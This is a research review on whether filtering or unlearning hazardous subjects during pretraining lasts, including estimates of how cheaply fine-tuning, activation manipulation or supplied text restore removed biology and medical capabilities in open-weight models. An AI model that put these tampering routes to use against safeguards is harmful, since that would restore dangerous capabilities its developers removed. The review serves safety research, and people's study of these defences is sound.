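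Filtering becomes more effective as models grow to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford worry that this trend could reverse at larger scales. A sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a user or a search tool supplies. Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi's models stop at about 1 billion, which is too small to test this concern.

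Better targeting might reduce the leaks that matter. A topic classifier removes text about medicine, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at medicine, which may not be the same text. Rathi and Radford suggest estimating each example's influence on the capability and filtering by that. The first results of a similar idea are discouraging. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on various behaviors. Deleting the top 10% worked no better than deleting documents at random, except when the behavior was refusal. But that experiment tested behaviors learned in fine-tuning, and factual knowledge from pretraining may be easier to trace to its sources.

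The nearest thing to a large-scale test comes from models meant to have no knowledge of the recent past. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers used a document-level classifier to reject anything with signs of a later date, but when asked who was president in 1936, the model still named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Such leaks typically come from modern documents with a wrong date and old books with a modern introduction or footnotes. Most of the text in these old books is what the developer wants, as with the documents that contained stray French in GPT-2's data.

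Another project, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), traced two such leaks to individual volumes with faulty metadata. Its model had learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers expect leakage to get harder to prevent at larger scale.

Levine and colleagues' results fit the worry about size. Their 7-billion-parameter model already showed knowledge of Roosevelt and the New Deal, and their 13-billion-parameter model also showed knowledge of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. But the smaller model was an earlier version, so the training text or the filter may have changed, and nobody has counted the postwar documents in either model's training text.

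## Teaching the removed subject back: how long the removal lasts

Anyone who has a filtered model's weights and enough virology papers can fine-tune the model until it learns virology. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think a developer can only hope to make this burdensome.

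Researchers measure tamper resistance by fine-tuning a model on the removed subject and recording how much training it takes for the capability to return. They often count this training in steps, which are single updates of the weights. A step can use a handful of examples or thousands, so tokens and compute are easier to compare.

### Why unlearning wears off

Unlearning can make a model do badly on a subject without removing the subject from its weights. To find out how often this happens, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others. They calculated

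$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

A model that had really lost the tested facts could not recover them this way, but the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was above 88%.

The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model gets 60% of four-choice questions right, a ratio of 88% means that the unlearned model gets 52.8% right after retraining. Guessing alone would get 25%, so the model has regained 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. Retraining also brought the removed subject back after stronger unlearning, even when that unlearning had badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

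*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) provides more direct evidence that the knowledge stayed in the model. It fine-tuned unlearned models on general web text instead of the removed biology, and their biology scores returned to about their original level, in most cases within 100 steps. A model could hardly learn that much biology from so little general text. Unlearning must therefore have left the knowledge in the weights and only stopped the model from using it.

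In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models for at most 50 steps. O'Brien and colleagues list this paper among many studies in which several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid a safeguard.

Rathi and Radford got similar results in 2026 with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject and that they consider one of the most durable. RMU left their model with a much higher loss on medical text than filtering did, but the loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. How little a model seems to know about a subject after removal is therefore a poor guide to how long the removal will last.

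Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models trained on document-filtered data. Relearning medicine then took 1.3 to 1.5 times as much text as with the filter alone, or only about 50,000 more tokens.

### A filter that outlasted the test

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on text about the removed biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. In the ten earlier studies they use for comparison, each study's longest run was between 8 and 3,000 steps.

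O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models improved on WMDP-Bio but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. They also tested an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text. After a small amount of fine-tuning, that model's score returned to the unfiltered baseline.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if the filtered models had never learned the subject. It also means that the many people who fine-tune open-weight models for legitimate purposes won't restore the removed knowledge by accident.

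The test favored the attacker in one respect, because the fine-tuning papers came from the collection behind the WMDP questions. But the 10,000 steps used only 305 million tokens. That is 0.055% of the 550 billion in the models' original training, or about as much text as 73 of its 131,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They claim only that filtering offers some resistance to fine-tuning, which they hope is enough against people with little data.

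Manipulating the models' internal activity, without any fine-tuning, was surprisingly effective at raising scores on the multiple-choice test but not on its answer-only version, so the researchers suspect that it improved the models' guessing. They also tried adding false biology to the final phase of pretraining to make the ignorance last longer. On the multiple-choice test, the models relearned slightly more slowly. On the other measures, the false documents were more likely to raise scores than lower them, perhaps because they familiarized the models with the vocabulary.

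The effects of filtering do not last this well for every kind of content. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned another team's models to comply with harmful requests, and the models pretrained without toxic and harmful text resisted this training only slightly better than the unfiltered ones. These models had just 1.7 billion parameters, but the result fits a pattern that Casper and colleagues see across several studies. The effects of filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seem to last longer than those of filtering out a niche topic or a simple behavior such as toxicity.

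### What fifty dollars buys

Maiwald and colleagues, who study protein models, describe the result for the 6.9-billion-parameter models differently. They write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens, and that undoing the filter would therefore cost less than $100. They estimate that one fine-tuning run takes about 10 hours on a single specialized chip, at $5 an hour.

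The price is about right. O'Brien and colleagues needed roughly 15,632 chip-hours for the original training on 550 billion tokens. At the same speed, 305 million tokens would take

$$15{,}632 \times \frac{0.305}{550} \approx 8.7 \text{ hours}$$

The $50 of fine-tuning raised the filtered models' scores, but they stayed below the unfiltered model's. A full recovery would cost more, and nobody has measured how much more.

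The standard was also fairly strict. Fine-tuning improved every model's score, including the unfiltered model's, so the filtered models had to catch up with a rising score. They might have come closer to the unfiltered model's score from before fine-tuning.

The difference between the two readings may not matter much to an attacker with a moderate budget. A run 20 times as long would cost about $1,000 in computing. It would also use about 6 billion tokens, so the attacker would have to find that much relevant text or train on the same papers many times.

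### Relearning medicine from less than a book

Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text a model needs before it predicts new medical text as well as the unfiltered model does. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model unlearned with RMU, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Document filtering therefore gave little more protection than unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a difference of more than a factor of ten.

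Glarou and Jaggi used the same measure and report the actual amounts. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed.

| Parameters | Document filter | Document filter and RMU | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The document filter had removed a fifth of the corpus, but the largest model trained on the filtered text needed only about 100,000 tokens to relearn the removed subject, which is less text than a full-length book.

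In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, token removal lasted about twice as long as document filtering, compared with almost nine times as long in Rathi and Radford's. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was stricter. Rathi and Radford's largest model was also bigger, and token removal seems to gain more from model size than document filtering does.

### Restoring protein models

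The clearest case of full recovery comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the viral sequences they had left out. The table shows the cost of fine-tuning the models with the widest filter (tier 0) until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The researchers report most of these costs as numbers of arithmetic operations, converted here to dollars at their rate of $4 per chip-hour.

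| Parameters | To match the loss on viral proteins | To match predictions about viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

Even the maximum of $79 overstates the filter's durability where safety is concerned. The loss figures for the three larger sizes are for viruses that infect bacteria and for viruses of unknown type, which took the most fine-tuning. At 650 million parameters, teaching the model about these viruses cost $14–15, compared with about $4–6 for the group that Maiwald and colleagues call pathogens of concern and at most $2 for the other viruses that infect humans.

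On some sets of laboratory measurements, the fine-tuned models' rank correlation was still up to 0.136 lower than that of the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, their loss on those proteins rose by 0.011–0.026 nats, which was more than the filter had changed it but far less than the improvement on viral proteins.

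The recovery doesn't seem superficial, though. Maiwald and colleagues gave a recovered 3-billion-parameter model and an unfiltered one the same further training on laboratory measurements. On viral proteins that neither had trained on, their rank correlations differed by no more than 0.001.

Some of the capability came back even without viral data. When the researchers trained the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its rank correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before that model received the same training. But the training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so with both models trained, the gap shrank by only about a fifth. The filtered language models gained nothing from unrelated text. That doesn't conflict with the protein result, because measurements of other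 proteins teach the same task and are therefore more closely related to the removed subject.

There is less evidence for other biological models. Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2, the genome model, on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of its dual-use capabilities. Since Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, nobody can tell how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning reversed.

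*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), introduces BioRiskEval, a test for this kind of tampering. It concludes that fine-tuning can bypass the filters, and so can probing, which reads information from a model's internal states. The post argues that some of the knowledge persists despite filtering. If so, fine-tuning may partly bring out what a model has already learned from other data, which would help explain why it takes so little compute.

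### Why the figures are so far apart

One filtered model relearned the removed subject after 100,000 tokens, while another still had not after 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. The experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Removed subject | Largest model | Measure of recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Still below the unfiltered model after 305 million tokens |
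| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Loss on medical text | Recovered after 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical text | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens (document filter) or 0.23 million (token removal) |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins, predictions about mutations | Recovered for under $80 |

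The measure probably matters most for the language models, because a medical article consists largely of ordinary words and stock phrases. A model can learn to predict those from a few dozen articles without learning which drug treats which disease.

For example, suppose that a tenth of the tokens in medical text depend on medical facts. An unfiltered model has a loss of 3.0 on those tokens and 2.0 on the rest, and a filtered one has 5.0 and 2.2. Their average losses are

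$$0.1 \times 3.0 + 0.9 \times 2.0 = 2.10 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 \times 5.0 + 0.9 \times 2.2 = 2.48$$

Now someone fine-tunes the filtered model on a little medical text. It gets used to the style, so its loss on the ordinary tokens falls to 1.8, but it learns few facts, and its loss on those only falls to 4.8. Its average is then

$$0.1 \times 4.8 + 0.9 \times 1.8 = 2.10$$

By this measure, the model has fully recovered, although it has regained only a tenth of the missing factual knowledge. These numbers are invented, and the real split may be less extreme. But the comparison in both medical experiments favors the filtered model in this way, because only that model has just been trained on medical text.

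An accuracy test is harder to pass because the model has to know particular facts, some of which may appear in only a few papers. But the protein models needed less retraining to regain their ability to predict mutations than to bring their loss on viral sequences back down, perhaps partly because the two measures covered different viruses.

The target was also lower in the medical experiments. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model had about 20 billion tokens of pretraining, compared with 550 billion for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. An unfiltered model that small has learned relatively few medical facts, so a filtered one doesn't have much to catch up on. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 0.1 million tokens how quickly a much larger model would become competent in medicine.

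### Whether larger models need more text

Larger models learn more from each example, which might make a filter easier to undo as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that their larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computing used for pretraining. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to match the loss on viral proteins. Their larger models improved faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind.

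Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the text needed for recovery as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the largest had about 30 times as many pretraining tokens as the smallest. Even if every model had needed the same amount of text to recover, the share would have been about 30 times smaller for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so any difference in share between their models reflects a difference in the amount of text needed.

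Glarou and Jaggi's figures illustrate the problem. For the document filter, the amount of text fell by about a quarter from the smallest model to the largest, but as a share of pretraining it fell to about a twelfth. For token removal, the amount rose while the share fell. Both groups could say this result agrees with theirs.

The increase for the protein models is also less certain at the largest size. To match the loss on viral proteins, the 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1–4.6 billion billion operations and the 3-billion-parameter model needed 14–24 billion billion. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as many operations for each token, and dividing its range by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9 billion billion, which overlaps with the smaller model's range. The number of tokens needed clearly rose between 150 and 650 million parameters, but between 650 million and 3 billion it may have risen, stayed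 the same or fallen.

How much protection a filter would give a much larger model depends partly on whether larger models need more tokens to relearn the removed subject. If the number of tokens stayed constant, the cost would grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and restoring a protein model with 100 billion parameters would cost roughly $1,600–2,600. If the number of tokens also grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would cost about $50,000–90,000. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the lower estimate would hardly be an obstacle, and a well-funded group could pay even the higher one. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments.

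### Whether data is the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data, since computing is cheap. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. The researchers suggest that collecting high-quality text for fine-tuning could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Dangerous material may be even harder to collect than the fairly harmless WMDP papers.

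Their own experiment partly supports this. Fine-tuning on a large collection of papers chosen by experts still did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one. Someone with fewer or less relevant papers would presumably gain less from the same amount of compute.

But the $200,000 is a weak estimate of what an attacker would have to spend. It includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and WMDP covers other subjects besides biology. The biology papers had already been published, so much of the expense was probably expert time. The argument also depends on how well a cheaper, less carefully chosen dataset would work, which nobody has established. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort put into such a dataset and its effect is poorly understood. As a precaution, they did not release the documents their filters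 had removed.

The argument largely fails for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing the sequences out of their estimate because most of the relevant data is public. An attacker with little expertise can also pick out the viral sequences by using the same organism labels that make the filter precise.

Maiwald and colleagues do find it somewhat encouraging that their models learned little about one virus family from data on the others. Restricting access to data about a dangerous virus could therefore work where filtering alone does not, if the data isn't already public.

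Even where data is scarce, the removal may last only until one person collects enough to fine-tune an open-weight model. That person can publish the new weights, and everyone else can download them without collecting any data. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

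## Training on the data but confining or suppressing what it teaches

A model can still learn some of a removed subject from documents the filter misses, and anyone with the weights can train it on the rest. Several research groups have tried to fix this by training on the flagged documents instead of removing them. Some confine what the model learns from these documents to a part of the network that they can delete, and others use the documents to steer the model away from the subject. If that works better than leaving the documents out, a developer who wants to limit capabilities may not need data minimization.

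### Gradient routing

Training changes each weight according to a gradient, which shows how that weight affects the loss. Normally, any document can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block the gradients of chosen text in most of the network, so that this text mainly changes a part set aside for it. Their method for removing a subject has three steps:

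1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train on everything, but on flagged tokens slow down or even reverse the learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of it.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train very briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

Researchers first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained to write children's stories. They tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data made the subject hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, the unlabeled forest stories stayed in the filtered data, and gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But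 routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data the researchers routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call absorption. Once the labeled stories have taught the extra neurons about forests, those neurons also respond to forests in unlabeled stories. Because these neurons already predict the forest words fairly well, the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less about forests. In another test, they routed only the token "California" to a single internal dimension. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

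A virology test on a model of 700 million parameters gave messier results. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "influenza" and "PCR". Deleting the marked part raised the loss by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so that part had held a lot besides virology. After 32 repair steps on web text and some retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above it on web text. The model ended up worse at biology in particular, but retraining on two papers is a very small attempt to restore what was removed.

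### Masking more strictly

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a small removable part $\theta_F$ and the rest, $\theta_R$. If $\eta$ is the size of a training step and $\ell$ is the loss, the updates are, in simplified form,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{flagged text:} \quad & \theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}\,\ell(\theta_F, \theta_R), \quad \theta_R \text{ unchanged} \\
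\text{clearly harmless text:} \quad & \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_R}\,\ell(0, \theta_R), \quad \theta_F \text{ unchanged} \\
\text{all other text:} \quad & \text{both parts learn as usual}
\end{aligned}$$

On flagged text, the whole network makes the prediction, but training updates only the removable part. On clearly harmless text, the removable part is switched off, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without it. After training, the developer sets the removable part's parameters, $\theta_F$, to zero.

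Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled text leaks into the rest of the network by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to be forgotten. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The finished model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leak got smaller as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

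Like the random label errors in the token-filtering experiment, this is probably a mild test, because the unlabeled stories closely resembled the labeled ones. If a classifier had missed a specialty entirely, the removable part might absorb less of it.

In the next, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An existing classifier had sorted the articles by topic. They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter drops the biology articles, and the strict filter also drops those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much of the training on a subject each method effectively wasted. For example, 95% means that a model trained on unfiltered data would predict text on the subject equally well after 5% of the computing.

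| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers are gains. The compute saved by filtering went to training on other subjects, so the filtered models learned those subjects better than the unfiltered model did.

By the measure used for token filtering, the weak filter slowed the learning of biology by a factor of about 20 and masking by a factor of about 100, though rounding alone means the second factor could be anywhere from 67 to 200. But masking also reduced effective training on the neighboring subjects by a third compared with the weak filter. It did less harm to those subjects than the strict filter did, while removing more biology.

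Masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering when the researchers retrained the models on biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss, while the weakly filtered one needed 85 million and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. The masked model's small advantage over the weakly filtered one disappeared when Shilov and colleagues started from less-trained filtered models that were as weak as the masked model on general text.

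The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so 92 million is two thirds of the biology the unfiltered model had read. Glarou and Jaggi restored a filtered medical model with only 0.1 million tokens, but this gap may partly reflect how the models were retrained rather than how durable the methods are. Each retraining step here used about 260,000 tokens of biology, so even the unlearned model, which recovered in 50 steps, seems to have needed a lot of text. Glarou and Jaggi used 41,000 tokens per step and chose the learning rate that restored medicine fastest. The ratios between methods are therefore more informative than the amounts.

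### Several models from one training run

A developer might want to offer hospitals a model with knowledge of virology and the general public one without it. With filtering, the developer has to train a separate model for each group. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce all the versions in one training run.

One method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. On virology text, the shared network and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, and in the main experiments the shared network learned from it half of the time. On general text, the shared network learns, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the network learns to work with one. To serve a user who shouldn't have access to virology knowledge, the developer switches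 the virology module off. With modules for four subjects, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations.

Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio, the share of its training that the unfiltered model needed to perform as well as the model being tested. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and low for removed ones. The table shows results for filtering and two other methods on a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics in place of dangerous subjects. With adapters, the developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. With unlearning, the developer trains on everything and then trains the model to give uninformative predictions on the unwanted topics.

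| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules' results are very close to those of filtering in every column. The removal is weak, since a ratio of 0.78 means a slowdown by a factor of only about 1.3, but stories about aliens have much in common with other stories.

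The researchers then turned to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. At 800 million parameters, one modular run again roughly matched five filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the modular models stayed close to a model filtered to keep only virology, except for the largest, which did unexpectedly well on virology. Roland and colleagues attribute that result to their training settings. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

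In this experiment, filtering became more effective as model size increased. Fine-tuning on a fixed sample of about half a million tokens also restored less of the removed subjects in larger models. But a fixed sample is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data, so this result doesn't show how much text a determined attacker would need.

Adapters matched filtering about as well as modules did in the realistic test, but they interfered with each other when the researchers switched on several at once. Modules showed their clearest advantage when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter model. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering or adapters. General performance was slightly lower with modules, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Even at 0.60, though, the model predicts text on the removed subjects as well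 as an unfiltered model that has done 60% of its training.

All of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They copy the experts that the router selects unusually often for hazardous text, weaken the originals, and train the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text. Then they remove the copies and clean up what remains with a light round of RMU. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model than any in the experiments above, removing the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points.

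After another 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best unlearned model's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. This result is less reassuring for an open-weight release. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the copied experts during fine-tuning, so that they absorb hazardous knowledge, and removes them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so any hazardous knowledge added by fine-tuning has to go into the remaining weights.

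### Training against the removed documents

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, has no removable part. It begins with an ordinary document filter and then uses some of the removed documents to make the model worse at the subject. Training on the filtered corpus proceeds as usual, but after every 50 steps the algorithm takes one step on medical documents in the wrong direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\ \text{medical documents})$$

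The plus sign means that the weights move to increase the loss, which is called gradient ascent. The experiments used a more elaborate update rule, but the principle is the same. The constant $c$, which sets the strength, was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute used in training.

The suppression steps used only the most medical quarter of the text that the filter had removed. Glarou and Jaggi chose these documents more cautiously because DETER trains the model to do badly on any harmless page misclassified as medical, which does more harm than filtering the page out.

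The last three columns of the results table give the increase in loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Tokens to relearn medicine | Compared with the filter alone | Medicine | Biology | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times | +3.94 | +1.01 | +0.10 |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times | +4.19 | +0.73 | −0.05 |
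| 521 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times | +4.79 | +0.70 | +0.17 |
| 1,030 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

At about 1 billion parameters, relearning medicine took roughly 20 times as much text with the filter and suppression together as with the filter alone, and 9 times as much as with token removal. The combination also damaged biology less than token removal did, and most of the damage it did came from the filter.

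Suppressing the subject during training seems essential. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same documents after training, the 521-million-parameter model needed only about 5% more text to recover than with the filter alone. They don't know why the timing matters so much.

As with RMU, a high loss doesn't guarantee that the suppression will last. Training algorithms keep a running average of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. In a test with the smallest model, using a single combined average raised the loss on medical articles by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but the model relearned medicine just as fast. Combining the averages also ruined the model's predictions of biology abstracts.

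The factor of 20 is for predicting medical articles, and Glarou and Jaggi's exam questions confirm that a model can regain this ability before it regains the facts. At 521 million parameters, when the model that relied on filtering alone had caught up on articles, its loss on medical exam answers had not fallen at all. DETER's lead is also less clear on exam answers. After Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest models for up to 16 million tokens, DETER was still ahead of the document filter but no longer ahead of token removal.

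2.09 million tokens is about as much text as 17 full-length books. Training a model of this size on that much text takes around $6 \times (1.03 \times 10^9) \times (2.09 \times 10^6) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues got from their chips, one chip would finish in less than half a minute, at a cost of a few cents. DETER would matter in practice if the growth in the table continued to much larger models, or if an attacker had trouble finding the text. For medicine, an attacker would have no trouble getting the text or the computing power.

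### What the developer has to keep

A developer practicing data minimization would leave out medical text it has no use for, but these methods need that text for training. A plain filter also needs some examples from the forget domain to train its classifier, but the developer can delete everything the filter flags before training the model. Masking and modular pretraining use the flagged documents throughout training. For DETER's largest model, the suppression steps used roughly 400 million tokens of medical text, about 200 times as much as an attacker needs to undo the suppression. This estimate assumes that the suppression steps were as large as ordinary steps.

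Filtering is still useful. If the labels are accurate and the developer wants only one public model, masking lasts about as long as filtering but is less efficient. Suppression works best when combined with filtering, since without it the smallest DETER model lost more general performance for the same resistance. But in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, the most durable limit came from removing medical documents from ordinary training and keeping some of them to train against. If a developer deletes all of those documents, as strict minimization would require, the removed capability is easier to restore.

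The legal rule may not forbid keeping the medical pages. If the stated purpose is to make a model resist medical fine-tuning, medical text is relevant and perhaps necessary, so the result again depends on how the purpose is drafted. It is harder to show that no less intrusive alternative exists. For a closed model, refusing to fine-tune it on medicine would probably be enough. The developer of an open-weight model would have to argue that forcing an attacker to find 2 million tokens instead of 100,000 justifies processing millions of pages, some of which describe the illnesses of identifiable people.

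One could argue that the developer only needs to hold the data briefly and under control, and DETER can at least shorten that period. When suppression started 60% of the way through training, the 521-million-parameter model needed 16 times as much text to recover the unwanted capability as it did with the filter alone. This was slightly better than the 13.5 times when suppression ran from the start. However, the damage to biology rose from +0.70 to +1.02, and the number of suppression steps stayed the same, so starting late shortens the time the developer holds the data without reducing the amount needed. A developer who regularly trains new models would also need the documents again for each one.

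The inventors of removable parts expect developers to keep the full model long term. Jin and colleagues list as a requirement that the developer can still offer the full capability to authorized users. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which describes a similar system of removable experts, states that the developer "always holds two forms of the model". Filtering the training data instead avoids creating a more capable version that someone could steal or leak.

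The danger posed by the full model, the version with nothing deleted, depends on the training settings. In the main Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, this model was already poor at biology, with 85% of its training on the subject effectively wasted. Looser masking reduced that figure to 30% and made the full model far more useful, but it also weakened removal from the public version, which effectively lost 88% of its biology training instead of 99%.

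DETER never produces a version of the model that is competent in the forget domain, but the developer has to store a collection of documents that a classifier has ranked by relevance to that domain. If an attacker mainly lacks good data, this collection would supply it. Filtering produces the same ranking, but the developer can destroy it afterward. If the documents come from the public web, a leak would reveal few new facts and mostly save the attacker the work of sorting.

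The privacy side of the conflict is easier to reduce. Suppressing medical knowledge doesn't require knowing whose illness a page describes, so a developer could first remove names and other identifying details from the flagged documents, though this will miss some in free text. Removing them matters most for modular pretraining, where the shared network learned from half of the sensitive batches. Deleting a module doesn't remove what the shared network learned, which may include personal details.

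## What leaving data out does not prevent

The methods described so far act only on what a model learns in training. A filtered model may still get the missing information from its user or a search tool, or work it out from related facts. Some things developers worry about, such as a readiness to deceive, also aren't information that a filter could find and remove.

### Reading what it never learned

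O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use risky biology in the prompt. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP collection and had it write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a layperson would find hard without it and trivial with it. They gave the models only the question in the closed-book version of the test and added the abstract in the open-book version.

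The filtered models did well on the open-book version, unsurprisingly, since the researchers had asked for questions that anyone who can read the abstract can answer. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, made the filtered models less likely to answer correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. It also helped against prompts that contained 16 other questions with their correct answers. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. Presumably the fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies what the filter removed.

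For a closed model, the ability to use supplied information can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users. A hospital and the general public could then use the same model, without the removable modules described in the previous section.

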